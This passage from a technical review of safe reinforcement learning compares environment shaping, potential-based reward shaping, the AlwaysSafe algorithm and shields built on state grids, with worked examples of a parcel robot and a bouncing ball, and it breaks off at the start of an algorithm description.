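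The bound is probably too optimistic. Its proof uses a lemma that if two policies' action probabilities differ by at most x in total in every state, their values differ by at most x × R_max/(1 − γ). A small example contradicts this lemma. An agent earns 1 per step until it takes a wrong action, and nothing after that. With γ = 0.9, an agent that never errs has a value of 10. An agent that errs 10% of the time has a value of about 4.7, so it loses 5.3, but the lemma's limit is 2. The proof works if the bound's second term is multiplied by a further 1/(1 − γ), which makes that term a hundred times larger at γ = 0.99.

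The paper also covers versions that change only the rewards or only the transitions. Changing only the rewards is more practical outside a simulator, since an engineer can rewrite a robot's rewards but not the physics of the building. The guarantee for this version also requires the true transitions to be close to those of the altered environment, where the agent lands evenly among the ground states of an abstract state. The bound multiplies any mismatch by 2γ/(1 − γ)², or 19,800 at γ = 0.99, before applying the other factors, so it is informative only when the mismatch is almost zero.

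### The gathering and catching games

Kamalaruban and colleagues tested the method on two games. In the first, an agent moves left or right along 15 cells for up to 30 steps. A star at the far end is worth 1 and ends the game. A plus sign four cells from the start is worth 0.04 and reappears each time the agent collects it. A dot at a random position is worth 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The full state consists of the positions of the agent and the three objects, which gives 15⁴ = 50,625 states. Only the positions of the agent and the star matter for the best policy, so φ keeps only those two, which leaves 225 abstract states.

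The agent learned by policy gradient, a method that adjusts a policy in the direction that increases its reward. In the original environment, it settled on a poor strategy, such as collecting the nearest plus sign. Averaged over 30 runs, training in the altered environment did better than both training in the original one and potential-based reward shaping, an older method that adds bonuses to the reward. Kamalaruban and colleagues repeated this comparison over 30 runs in the second game, where an agent catches falling objects and φ reduces 72,000 states to 1,200.

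The comparison favours environment shaping, however, because the two methods didn't start with the same knowledge. The expert gave environment shaping an abstract policy that goes straight to the star. The older method had to derive its bonuses from a policy the agent learned over 50,000 iterations in the original environment, where it tends to get stuck. An expert who knows that the star is the goal could have based those bonuses on the distance to it. The results show that knowing a good abstract policy can speed up learning, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from that knowledge and how much from the method.

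### What environment shaping does to the best safe policy

Neither game includes a safety cost. If the dot were a person whom the agent shouldn't run into, the rewards in the altered environment wouldn't depend on that person, because φ ignores the dot. But the agent still sees the dot, so a separate cost signal could teach it to wait until the way is clear. The agent couldn't learn this if StateShaping had merged the states.

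An agent that can see the hazard may still lose the optimal safe policy, because the margin δ can change how the other policies compare. Suppose the parcel robot has three routes to a desk. The route through a crowd has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The long corridor has a reward of 0.9 and the service lift 0.75, both at no cost. If the cost limit is 0, the robot should take the corridor. An expert who considers only reward picks the crowd route as π_φ and asks for a margin of 0.5. The smallest reward reductions that create this margin bring both the corridor and the lift down to 0.5. The crowd route is still the best without a cost limit, as the guarantee requires. Under the limit, though, the corridor and the lift are now tied, so the robot may take the lift and lose 0.15 of the original reward per delivery.

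Changing the transitions causes a second problem, because the agent also measures its costs in the altered environment, where it lands in each ground state of an abstract state equally often. If people stand in the robot's way more often in the real building than in the altered environment, the robot underestimates its expected cost, as it did with the night logs.

The margin can also improve safety if the expert chooses a safe policy as π_φ, which the construction allows because π_φ doesn't have to be the policy with the highest reward. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove, without relying on the faulty lemma, that a policy within ε of the optimum departs from π_φ in any state with probability at most ε/δ. If each step costs at most 1, the agent's expected cost over H steps in the original environment can exceed that of π_φ by at most (ε/δ) × H(H + 1)/2. For 30 steps this is 465 × ε/δ, so ε/δ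 has to be about 0.0001 to keep the excess below 0.05. This requirement is demanding, and the bound covers only the finished policy. π_φ also has to choose a single action in each abstract state, so in the two-state corridor it could earn at most 0.5, and only if φ kept the empty and occupied states apart.

### Potential-based shaping moves every policy by the same amount

The older method in the gathering game avoids the problem of the three routes. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential-based reward shaping in 1999. The engineer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which says how promising each state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives its normal reward plus

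F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The bonus is positive when the robot moves to a sufficiently more promising state, and the robot pays it back if it returns. Over an episode of T steps that begins in s₀ and ends in s_T, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the terms for the first and last potentials remain. If Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is −Φ(s₀) regardless of what the robot did. In a task without an end, the last potential's term shrinks to zero as long as Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) covers the infinite case under the same conditions. It also proves that, even for an engineer with certain kinds of partial knowledge of the environment, potential-based terms are the only additions to the reward that are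 sure to preserve the optimal policies.

In a CMDP, the expected cost depends on the policy and the environment, and F changes neither. The same policies therefore stay within the limit, and F shifts the expected reward of each by the same constant, so the optimal safe policy stays the same, even if it is stochastic. If the robot starts in a state with a potential of 0.4 and we ignore discounting, the three routes are worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0.35 after shaping, and the corridor is still 0.15 better than the lift. The same reasoning applies to an agent that maximises r − λc for some fixed λ, because the shift doesn't depend on λ.

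This argument requires shaping to preserve the order of all policies, not just the optimal one, because the cost limit may rule the optimal policy out. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states this stronger result and adds that it holds whether or not the potential is a good guide. Environment shaping protects the policies close to one chosen target but can reorder the rest, so the CMDP argument doesn't cover it.

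The condition on final states matters especially when a violation ends the episode. Suppose Φ rises to 0.8 near the recipient's desk, and the robot hits somebody there. If the engineer forgets to set the potential to zero at the collision, the robot keeps a bonus of 0.8 that it would have lost by returning safely to the depot. If the engineer does set it to zero, the robot loses 0.8 when it collides. This loss only cancels what the robot gained on the way, so the shaped reward deters collisions no more than the original one does.

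*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward bonus into a potential-based one, but that Behboudian and colleagues later showed the converted bonus can still change the optimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues proposed an alternative that reduces the bonus to zero by the end of training.

### Learning the potential from merged states

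A good potential is hard to write by hand. The best one for speeding up learning is the optimal value function, which the agent doesn't have until it has finished learning. SARSA-RS, a method by Grześ and colleagues, gets an approximation from aggregated states while the agent learns. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation*, describe how it works. The designer supplies an aggregation φ, and the method keeps a value estimate V for each abstract state z. When the agent moves from z to z′ after k steps, having collected a discounted reward r in between, the method updates the estimate with a learning rate α:

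V(z) ← V(z) + α[r + γ^k V(z′) − V(z)]

The potential of a ground state is the current value of its abstract state, Φ(s) = V(φ(s)). Rewards propagate quickly through V because there are few abstract states. The policy still uses the ground states.

This makes SARSA-RS a much safer use of aggregation than StateShaping. If φ merges the empty corridor with the occupied one, the two have the same potential, but the robot can still go in one and wait in the other. A poor aggregation may give the robot misleading shaping rewards and slow its learning, but it doesn't remove the optimal safe policy or change its rank. The potential changes during training, and Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee extends to changing potentials. The cancellation in the sum above still requires the potential added when the agent enters a state to equal the potential subtracted when it leaves. If the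 method revises V in between, a small remainder is left, which disappears as V settles.

*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes a variant that solves the aggregated task first and uses its optimal values as the potential. Like environment shaping, this turns the solution of a smaller problem into rewards for the full one, but it adds them in the form that preserves the order of all policies. The paper also cites Wiewiora's 2003 result that, for Q-learning and the similar algorithm SARSA, shaping with a potential Φ is equivalent to starting the action values at Φ instead of zero, given the same experience. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess that is corrected with experience.

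An initial guess can still cause harm during training. If Φ comes from an aggregated task that ignores people in the corridor, the robot initially values an occupied corridor as highly as an empty one, and it may try to pass through more often until the cost signal corrects that estimate. The guarantee covers how finished policies compare and doesn't limit the number of collisions during training.

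Okudo and Yamada changed how the method merges states, because nobody can write a map φ for inputs such as camera images. People instead name a few subgoals, and the abstract state records how many the agent has reached, so n subgoals give n + 1 abstract states. Ten volunteers each named two subgoals for a four-room maze and for a pinball game, and five others described subgoals for a robot arm that picks up an object. The method learned faster than the alternatives in all three tasks. The comparisons measured learning efficiency, so they don't show whether faster learning also meant fewer accidents.

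### Shaping under safety constraints

Most shaping in safe reinforcement learning is potential-based. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) applies potential-based shaping in a CMDP as described above. The main example is a cart that balances a pole and has to reach a target beyond a hanging obstacle. The cart must let the pole tilt to pass under the obstacle. For safety, the pole must not fall or hit the obstacle, and the cart must stay within its track. Each violation has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. The reward is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, so the agent has little to learn from at first.

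To provide more guidance, Berducci and Grosu add a potential that measures how nearly the cart satisfies the requirements for reaching the target and for a comfortable ride. They leave the safety requirements out of the potential because the costs already cover them. They state that an optimal policy of the shaped CMDP is also optimal in the original one, and derive this from the 1999 theorem, which is for problems without a cost limit. The result also holds with a cost limit, because the potential changes every policy's return by the same constant and so doesn't change which policy is best among those within the limit. This requires the potential to be zero in the final state that the cart enters after a violation, a timeout or success.

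A separate mechanism keeps the cart safe during training. Before switching to a new policy, the algorithm estimates that policy's cost from data the old policy collected, and computes an upper bound that should hold with 95% confidence. It switches only if this bound is below a threshold. Berducci and Grosu compared this algorithm with an ordinary policy gradient method over five runs on a simpler task, in which the cart balances the pole near a target for 200 steps. With a well-chosen learning rate, both reduced their costs, and the ordinary method learned faster. With a learning rate ten times higher, the ordinary method's costs swung widely, while those of the cautious algorithm fell steadily apart from small fluctuations. Berducci and Grosu tested the potential separately, against two other ways of turning formal requirements into rewards, so the results don't show whether shaping itself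 increases or reduces violations during training.

Shaping the cost signal can invalidate comparisons with a safety threshold. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train a backup policy to make a violation as unlikely as possible, and let it take over when the risk of the agent's intended action is too high. They mention that reward shaping could speed up learning. If an engineer applied it to the backup policy's cost, the order of policies would stay the same, so the agent could still find the safest one, but the costs would no longer be probabilities. With an initial potential of 0.2 and no discounting, a policy with a 10% chance of a violation would have a shaped cost of −0.1, which is below any threshold an engineer might set. The agent would have to add the 0.2 back before comparing the cost with the threshold.

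## AlwaysSafe: merging only the states that do not differ in cost

StateShaping merges observations that have similar rewards, so it can treat a harmless drug concentration and a toxic one as the same. The AlwaysSafe algorithm of Simão and colleagues instead merges states only if they have the same cost, even if their rewards differ. The agent can use the merged states only to calculate a policy's cost, and choose its actions from the full state description.

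The algorithm is meant to keep every policy safe during training, so the agent can't discover the dangers by trial and error. Simão and colleagues therefore assume that an engineer supplies a model of the dangers in advance. They consider this reasonable because the model is often small. For example, a model for keeping a robot arm from overheating has to include how often the motor ran in the last hour, but not where the arm is supposed to reach.

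### The test for merging two states

A map φ is cost-preserving if any two ground states s₁ and s₂ that it merges meet two conditions, for every action a and every abstract state x:

C(s₁, a) = C(s₂, a)

Σ_s′ T(s₁, a, s′) = Σ_s′ T(s₂, a, s′), with both sums over the ground states s′ that φ maps to x

The first condition makes the immediate costs equal. The second makes later costs equal, because the agent has the same chance of reaching each abstract state from s₁ as from s₂. So a policy on the abstract states has the same expected cost in the abstract model as in the real environment. The weights w(s), which caused the problem with the night logs, no longer affect the cost, because an average of equal numbers is the same under any weights. The empty and occupied corridors fail the first condition.

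Checking every pair among millions of states by hand is impractical, so Simão and colleagues give a procedure for problems whose states are described by a set of variables. The engineer starts a list with the variables that the cost depends on directly, then adds every variable that influences the next value of one already on the list, under any action, and repeats this step until there are no more to add. φ keeps the variables on the list and drops the rest. In their supplement, they prove that the resulting φ is always cost-preserving. The proof assumes that each variable's next value is independent of the others' next values, given the current state and action.

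The repetition is easy to overlook. In a talk about the method, Simão and colleagues describe an electric taxi that incurs a safety cost only when it runs out of power. That cost depends directly only on the battery level. But if the taxi can recharge only in certain places, its location affects the battery level, so the model must keep location too. The passenger's location affects neither the battery level nor the taxi's location, so the model can leave it out. Stopping after the first pass would also remove the taxi's location, producing a model in which recharging works equally well everywhere.

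How much the recipe reduces the number of states depends on how many variables influence the cost, directly or through other variables. If the parcel robot's falls depend only on its position, the recipe reduces 20.7 million states to 200. If a low battery also makes the robot slip, 20,200 states remain, and if the parcels on board affect its balance as well, φ merges no states. The recipe can also keep more states than it needs to, because it keeps or drops whole variables and never merges just some of a variable's values.

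### A six-state example

In Simão and colleagues' running example, the state consists of a position (0, 1 or 2) and a binary feature y. The agent starts at position 0, and either action takes it to position 1, where y is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The agent then chooses between actions a and b, and the episode ends.

| At position 1 | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | reward 1, cost 1 | reward 0, cost 0 |
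| y = 1 | reward 0, cost 1 | reward 1, cost 0 |

Action a costs 1 and action b costs nothing, whatever y is. The recipe therefore drops y, and the six states become three.

This is the small case whose optimal safe policy is partly random. With p = 0.5 and a limit of 0.1, an agent that observes y takes action a one time in five when y = 0, which earns 0.1, and never when y = 1, which earns 0.5. The total is 0.6. An agent that ignores y has to choose a with the same probability q in both cases. Its expected cost is q, so q can be at most 0.1, and its expected reward is

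0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5

for any q. The merged agent is safe, and its cost estimate is exact, but it gives up a sixth of the achievable reward. In the corridor the merge hid a harm, whereas here it hides which action pays.

### Counting reward and cost on different states

The remedy is to plan with both descriptions at once. Simão and colleagues write the planning problem as a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints and which standard software solves efficiently. Its unknowns are frequencies. Let f_t(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in ground state s at step t and takes action a, and let g_t(x, a) be the same for abstract state x. The program is then

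maximise Σ f_t(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to Σ g_t(x, a) C̄(x, a) ≤ d, where g_t(x, a) is the sum of f_t(s, a) over the ground states in x

Further constraints make f follow the ground transitions and g follow the abstract ones. The reward comes from f, which distinguishes all the states, and the cost comes from g.

In the six-state example, the solution at position 1 has these frequencies:

| | Action a | Action b |
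|---|---|---|
| f, y = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| f, y = 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| g, y ignored | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The program computes a total cost of 0.1 and accepts the plan, which gives two policies. The ground policy uses f, so it chooses a with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20% when y = 0 and never when y = 1, and earns 0.6. The merged policy uses g, so it chooses a with probability 10% for either value of y and earns 0.5.

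The abstract part of the program is useful when the agent has the engineer's safety model but must learn the rewards and the ground transitions from experience. It would be redundant if the agent knew all the ground transitions. To learn them, Simão and colleagues build on OptCMDP, a 2020 algorithm by Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta. OptCMDP puts an error margin around each estimate and plans with the most favourable model inside the margins, which draws the agent towards actions it hasn't tried much.

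That optimism can make the ground policy unsafe. Suppose the agent estimates p at 0.5 with a margin of 0.1. The most favourable value is 0.4, because the agent gets its reward without incurring any cost when y = 1. The ground policy then chooses a with probability 0.1/0.4 = 25% when y = 0. If p is in fact 0.5, the cost is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, a quarter above the limit. The merged policy still chooses a with probability 10%, and its cost is 0.1 whatever p is, so it is safe from the first episode.

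### From the merged policy to the ground policy

AlwaysSafe chooses which policy to follow in each episode. The simplest version evaluates the ground policy's cost under the least favourable model inside the margins, and follows that policy only if the cost is within the limit. Otherwise, it follows the merged policy and collects more data.

This test is too strict when the best policy uses up the whole cost limit. In the example, the ground policy is planned for p = 0.4 and costs 0.15 when tested at p = 0.6. If the margin is e instead of 0.1, the tested cost is 0.1 × (0.5 + e)/(0.5 − e). This exceeds the limit of 0.1 for any e greater than zero, so the agent could train forever without passing.

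A second version therefore plans for a stricter limit, βd, and tests the result against the real limit d. β starts at 1, and after each failed test the algorithm lowers it by an amount proportional to the excess cost and plans again. With the step size from the experiments, α = 0.5, β falls to 0.75, then to about 0.69, and approaches two-thirds without reaching it, so a program has to allow for rounding. At β = 2/3, the ground policy chooses action a about 17% of the time when y = 0. Its cost is 0.1 if p is 0.6 and 0.083 if p is really 0.5, and it earns a reward of 0.583.

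As data accumulate, the margin shrinks and β rises. With a margin of 0.01, β is about 0.96 and the policy earns 0.598. The agent approaches the optimal safe policy from the safe side. If no stricter limit gives a workable plan, the agent goes back to the merged policy.

### Experiments in five small environments

Simão and colleagues tested the algorithm in three environments, and Simão's doctoral thesis, *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), added two more. The main baselines are OptCMDP and an algorithm that plans like AlwaysSafe but always follows the ground policy. The thesis also compares against Q-learning, which does not account for cost, and a planner that needs less computation because it treats its transition estimates as exact, while still using optimistic reward estimates. The results are averages over 100 runs.

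| Environment | Limit on expected cost | What φ drops | Over the limit during training | AlwaysSafe's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state loop | 3 | the whole state | OptCMDP, cheaper planner, Q-learning | optimal with tightening, lower without |
| Six states, p = 0.9 | 0.1 | feature y | OptCMDP, cheaper planner, ground policy alone | optimal with tightening, lower without |
| Cliff walking | 2 | nothing | OptCMDP and cheaper planner, for hundreds of episodes | smaller total loss than OptCMDP |
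| Taxi with fuel | 0 | passenger's location and destination | all baselines, in early episodes | below the optimum |
| Cost chain | 0.5 | a two-valued feature | OptCMDP and cheaper planner, in early episodes | optimal with tightening |

AlwaysSafe kept its expected cost within the limit in all five. In the six-state problem, that limit still allows a cost in one episode out of ten.

The six-state results match the values one can calculate. With p = 0.9, the optimal safe policy earns 0.20 and the merged policy 0.18. The version with the simple test never switched from the merged policy. When it planned for 90% of the limit, it switched after about 500 episodes, but the permanent 10% reduction kept it to 0.19. Only the version that adjusts β reached the optimal 0.20.

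The three-state loop is weaker evidence that merging reduces reward. At each of six steps, the agent can wait or move on, and the moves earn 1, 2 and 3 in turn at a cost of 1 each. If the agent starts in the first state, it can move three times and then wait, which earns 6 and is optimal. This rule depends only on the step number, which the merged policy is allowed to use, although Simão and colleagues write that the optimal policy can't be computed on the merged state. The linear program probably returned a different plan of equal value. Moving at every step in half the episodes and never in the other half also earns 6 on average. A merged policy based on that plan moves with probability one half at each step and earns only about 5.3. In Simão's longer run, the merged policy lost about 0.7 per episode, which fits this explanation.

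In cliff walking, the agent crosses a 4-by-6 grid, losing 1 per move and 100 for a fall. Walking near the edge has a safety cost. A nine-move route has a cost of 4 and an eleven-move route has none, so the best policy within the limit of 2 takes each route half the time. AlwaysSafe lost less reward in training than OptCMDP, and Simão and colleagues attribute this to the safety constraint, which kept the agent away from bad actions. The engineer's safety model may also have helped. Since φ merges nothing here, that model is a complete map of the grid, including where every move leads, which OptCMDP had to learn. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the constraint from that of the map.

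The method is at its weakest in the taxi problem. The limit there is 0, so there is no stricter limit to plan for, and Simão tested AlwaysSafe only with the merged policy. The taxi never ran out of fuel, but this policy ignores where the passenger is, so it can't do the job well. Merging also lost the most reward in the corridor example when the limit was 0. In the taxi problem, an agent that always followed the ground policy solved the task and learned faster than the other baselines to avoid running out of fuel, but it broke the limit at first. Of these two options, an engineer who can't accept any violations would have to choose the merged policy and accept worse service.

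The cost chain tests whether caution prevents exploration. The agent has to walk 20 steps to reach a large reward, while a small one is always available. Q-learning didn't find the optimal policy, even with optimistic starting values. AlwaysSafe found it without exceeding the cost limit, because it is cautious only about cost and optimistic about reward.

Early in training, the margins are wide and β can become very small, so tightening may make the ground policy so cautious that it collects less reward than the merged one. Simão therefore adds a floor for β, below which the agent uses the merged policy. In the three-state loop, a floor of about 0.9 reduced the total reward lost over 300 episodes from about 67 to about 43. In the six-state problem, where the merged policy is nearly optimal, low floors did best. Safety didn't depend on the floor in either case, and Simão leaves open how to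 choose it in a principled way.

### What the safety proof assumes

The merged policy's true expected cost stays within d because a cost-preserving φ gives every policy on the abstract states the same expected cost in the model as in reality, and the linear program keeps the expected cost in the model within d. The proof for the ground policy also relies on the true transitions lying inside the agent's margins, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ, where the engineer chooses δ. If they do, the true cost can't exceed the cost under the least favourable model, which the algorithm has checked.

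The experiments don't fully meet this last condition. Simão and colleagues state in the supplement that they used tighter margins than the theory requires, and that these margins don't depend on δ. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the margin after 100 visits is about 0.06, and the estimate is off by more than that about a quarter of the time. An error in the wrong direction could put a single run slightly over the limit without showing up in an average of 100 runs. The results are good evidence that the method works on average, but they don't test the guarantee. The merged policy avoids this problem because its safety doesn't depend on the margins.

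Both policies depend completely on the engineer's model. It must contain the correct costs and transitions between abstract states, and φ must be exactly cost-preserving. Suppose the parcel robot's engineer leaves out whether somebody is standing in the corridor and uses the night logs to set the cost of going. The merged policy then always goes, as before. The ground policy can tell the occupied corridor from the empty one, but it always goes as well, because the linear program uses a cost of 0.05 for both, which is within the limit. The test under the least favourable model uses the same cost figures, so the ground policy passes.

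More training doesn't correct this, because the linear programs in AlwaysSafe use the costs in the engineer's model and ignore those the agent observes. The robot could collide repeatedly by day without changing its policy. A simple safeguard would be to compare the predicted costs with the observed ones. The model predicts half a collision in ten rounds, but by day the robot would have about five. The comparison would soon reveal an error this large, though only after some harm. Simão and colleagues believe the algorithm would still be useful with a partially known safety model, but none of the experiments tests one. An engineer who is unsure about a variable should therefore keep it in the model, even though this may make the program larger, because omitting it can invalidate the guarantee. This is possible only if the state includes the variable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned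 Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) notes that step-by-step costs may be unable to express safety when the state is incomplete.

### Replacing the engineer's model with other knowledge

Simão and colleagues listed three open problems in 2021: finding the abstraction automatically, coping with an approximate safety model, and merging states during training without violating the limit. Simão's thesis repeated all three in 2023. The error bound from the corridor analysis partly addresses the second, at least for the merged policy in short tasks. For two steps, with a cost error of 0.01 per step and transition probabilities that differ by 0.02 in total, the bound is 0.03, so the robot would plan with a limit of 0.07 instead of 0.10. On the first problem, *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) builds an abstract safety model from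 the agent's experience, so the agent must first encounter some unsafe states.

Other work doesn't need an abstract safety model but assumes different knowledge. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), rewards, costs and transitions can all be unknown. The agent instead starts with one strictly safe policy whose expected cost it knows, and it aims for zero violations with high probability. For a parcel robot, such a policy could be to stay in the depot. A safe starting policy is harder to find for a system that can't simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight. Simão remarks that many methods assume a safe starting policy without explaining where it comes from, and suggests training it in a laboratory where violations do no harm.

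Other methods assume that the environment changes smoothly. *ActSafe* (2024) treats the transitions as unknown and the reward and cost functions as known, and maintains a conservative set of policies considered safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also requires safety in every training episode. It assumes that transitions, rewards and costs are Lipschitz continuous with known constants, so a small change in state or action has a limited effect on each of them. This assumption suits a drug concentration better than a staircase, where one centimetre can separate a cost of 0 from a cost of 1. An engineer working on a robot may find it easier to mark the stairs on a map, as AlwaysSafe requires, than to justify a smoothness constant for them.

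## Coarse safety models: shields on a grid and unsafe regions learned from experience

AlwaysSafe merges states only if their costs and transition probabilities match exactly, which is hard to achieve in a system with continuous readings such as position and speed. A coarser safety model can still prevent every violation if it is conservative. Shields rely on this principle and block any action that, according to their model, could lead to a violation.

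### How a shield treats merged states

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield from a safety rule and an abstract model of the environment before training starts. At every step, the shield either gives the agent a list of permitted actions or replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Otherwise the agent learns as usual from the full state.

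One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and the outflow is at most 1 litre per second. After opening or closing, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and could bring the level above 99. Opening it at 94 litres would often be harmless, but the shield has to allow for the worst case.

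The abstract model must be conservative, which means that it has to include everything the real environment might do. For a continuous system, engineers usually divide the state space into a grid of rectangular cells, each of which is an abstract state. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, define the shield on such a grid with three rules:

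- An action can lead from one cell to another if it can take at least one state in the first cell to at least one state in the second.
- The shield permits an action in a cell only if every cell it can lead to is safe.
- A cell is safe only if all its states satisfy the safety rule and the shield permits at least one action there.

The last two rules refer to each other, so the algorithm applies them repeatedly. It first treats every cell entirely within the allowed region as safe. It then removes cells with no permitted action, which may leave other cells without one, and continues until there are no more cells to remove.

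A single dangerous state therefore blocks an action in its whole cell. If a cell contains both the empty corridor and the occupied one from the earlier example, the shield stops the robot from going in either case. The robot never hits anyone, but it also delivers nothing. This is true however often people stand there according to the night logs, because the calculation doesn't use those frequencies.

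A cell can be unsafe even when each of its states has a safe action. For example, a robot in a passage may have to steer right near the left wall and left near the right wall. If one cell spans the whole passage, neither action is safe in every state of the cell, so the shield can't permit any action there.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, but only relative to the abstract model. The shield blocks an action only if the rule could then be violated in some environment that fits the model. The real environment may be less dangerous, but if it behaves in a way the model excludes, the guarantee no longer applies.

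In their experiments, the shielded agents broke no safety rules and usually learned faster than the unshielded ones. The two grid worlds had exact abstract models, so they don't show the drawbacks of coarse cells. In a more informative driving task, the car moves 3 pixels per step around a 480-by-480-pixel track, and the shield's only input is which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. A coarse description can therefore be enough if it includes the distinction that safety depends on.

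### The price of a coarse cell

Suppose the parcel robot drives along a corridor with stairs that begin at the 10-metre mark. It starts at 0.5 metres and has to deliver to a desk at 8.5 metres. It can wait or move forward exactly 1 metre, so moving forward is safe anywhere below 9 metres.

With cells 4 metres wide, the third cell runs from 8 to 12 metres and includes the top of the stairs. The shield treats the whole cell as unsafe, including the 2 metres of level floor before the stairs. From 7.5 metres the robot could move into that cell, so the shield blocks forward moves everywhere between 4 and 8 metres. The robot stops at 4.5 metres, although the stairs are still 5.5 metres away, and never reaches the desk.

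| Cell width | Cells in 12 metres | Shield permits forward moves below | Robot gets as far as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 | 4 m | 4.5 m |
| 2 m | 6 | 8 m | 8.5 m |
| 1 m | 12 | 9 m | 9.5 m |

All three shields keep the robot off the stairs, but only the finer two allow the delivery. Finer grids quickly become hard to compute in larger problems. Halving the cell width splits the range of each reading in the state into twice as many intervals, so a state with four readings has 16 times as many cells.

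The robot can wait, so the blocked region stops spreading. A system that can't stand still may lose every safe cell. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of a point that circles an obstacle at a constant distance from its centre and never touches the obstacle if it starts outside. But when they divide the area, which runs from −2 to 2 in both directions, into 16 square cells, all 16 count as unsafe.

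For example, suppose the obstacle has a radius of 0.9, so that it overlaps the four middle cells and makes them unsafe. In one time step, a point at (1, 0) moves to about (0.36, −0.93). It is still at distance 1 from the centre, outside the obstacle, but it is now in a middle cell, so the cell it came from is unsafe too. Points in the corner cells can move into these newly unsafe cells, so the corners also become unsafe. Each round of the calculation starts again from the worst point in a cell, which creates paths to the obstacle that no real point could follow.

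### Changing the coordinates before drawing the grid

Brorholt and colleagues solve this problem by converting the point's x and y coordinates to an angle and a distance from the centre before they draw the grid. The distance never changes, so the point stays in the same row of cells. If the obstacle lies within the innermost row, only that row is unsafe. This is a form of state reshaping that uses the physics of the system instead of reward data.

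They apply the idea to three control problems: a satellite that circles a centre and can move slightly inward or outward to avoid several obstacles, a ball that a machine has to keep bouncing, and a cart that balances a pole.

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates | Cells | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | x and y | angle and distance from the centre | 176,400 → 27,300 | 2 min 41 s → 10 s |
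| Bouncing ball | velocity and height | energy and velocity | 520,000 → 650 | 19 min → 1.3 s |
| Cart and pole | angle and angular velocity | angle and an adjusted angular velocity | 900 → 400 | under 1 s for both |

The ball shows the method at its best. It loses a random share of its energy at every bounce, and the machine can hit it downwards only when it is at least 4 metres up. The safety rule forbids the ball from coming almost to rest on the ground. The ball's prospects depend mainly on its energy, which for a mass of 1 kilogram is

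E = 9.81 × height + ½ × velocity²

A ball at rest at a height of 4 metres has an energy of 39.24 joules, as does a ball that leaves the ground at about 8.9 metres per second. States with equal energy lie along a curve in the original coordinates, so rectangular cells have to be small to follow it. In the new coordinates, these states lie along a straight line. Energy also stays constant during free flight, so the ball doesn't move into lower-energy cells until it bounces.

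If the grid uses energy and height instead of energy and velocity, every cell is unsafe. A ball 5 metres up has the same energy whether it is rising or falling at 3 metres per second, so energy and height merge two states with very different futures. Energy and velocity together determine the height, so they merge no states before the grid is drawn.

To find which cells can be reached from a given cell, the method converts that cell back to the original coordinates, applies the system's equations of motion, converts the result to the new coordinates and marks every cell it touches. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the resulting shield is safe for any transformation. If several original states share the same new coordinates, the conversion back returns all of them, and the shield must be safe for all of them. A bad transformation therefore makes the shield more restrictive but never less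 safe. StateShaping lacks this guarantee, and a bad merge can hide a toxic dose.

The paper's evidence for safety is this proof, as it reports no counts of violations. The proof assumes that the calculation finds every cell an action can reach. The software samples states from each cell and simulates them, so it could in principle miss a rare path. However, sampling took 19 minutes for the ball in its original coordinates, while a method guaranteed to find every reachable state took 41 hours.

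The reductions in cell numbers are also somewhat rough. Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye so that the old and new shields would look similar, and neither shield permits everything the other does. The eight-hundredfold reduction for the ball is too large to be explained by this choice of grid sizes, but the choice might partly explain the smaller reduction for the cart and pole.

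They knew of no energy-like quantity that would suit the cart and pole, so they built a transformation from a rough shield. On a 20-by-20 grid, repeating the safety calculation until it settled would have marked every cell unsafe. They stopped after three rounds, which gave an approximate boundary between permitted and blocked actions. They then fitted a cubic curve through the middle of the permitted region and replaced the angular velocity with its distance from that curve. The rough shield guarantees safety for only three steps, but they used it only to choose the coordinates, and the final shield comes from a full calculation.

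### Learning the unsafe regions from experience

In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, Ji and Filieri work without the model that a shield needs in advance. They aim to keep the probability that an episode ends in a violation below a threshold λ, such as 0.2.

Their algorithm summarises the agent's experience in an abstract model made of boxes, each labelled safe or unsafe. The main rule is that every unsafe state the agent has visited must lie in an unsafe box. A small share of the safe states it has visited may also lie in unsafe boxes, up to 5% in three of the four test environments and 15% in the fourth. This keeps the number of boxes manageable. Learning then proceeds in a loop:

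1. The agent explores the real environment while the algorithm records each transition.
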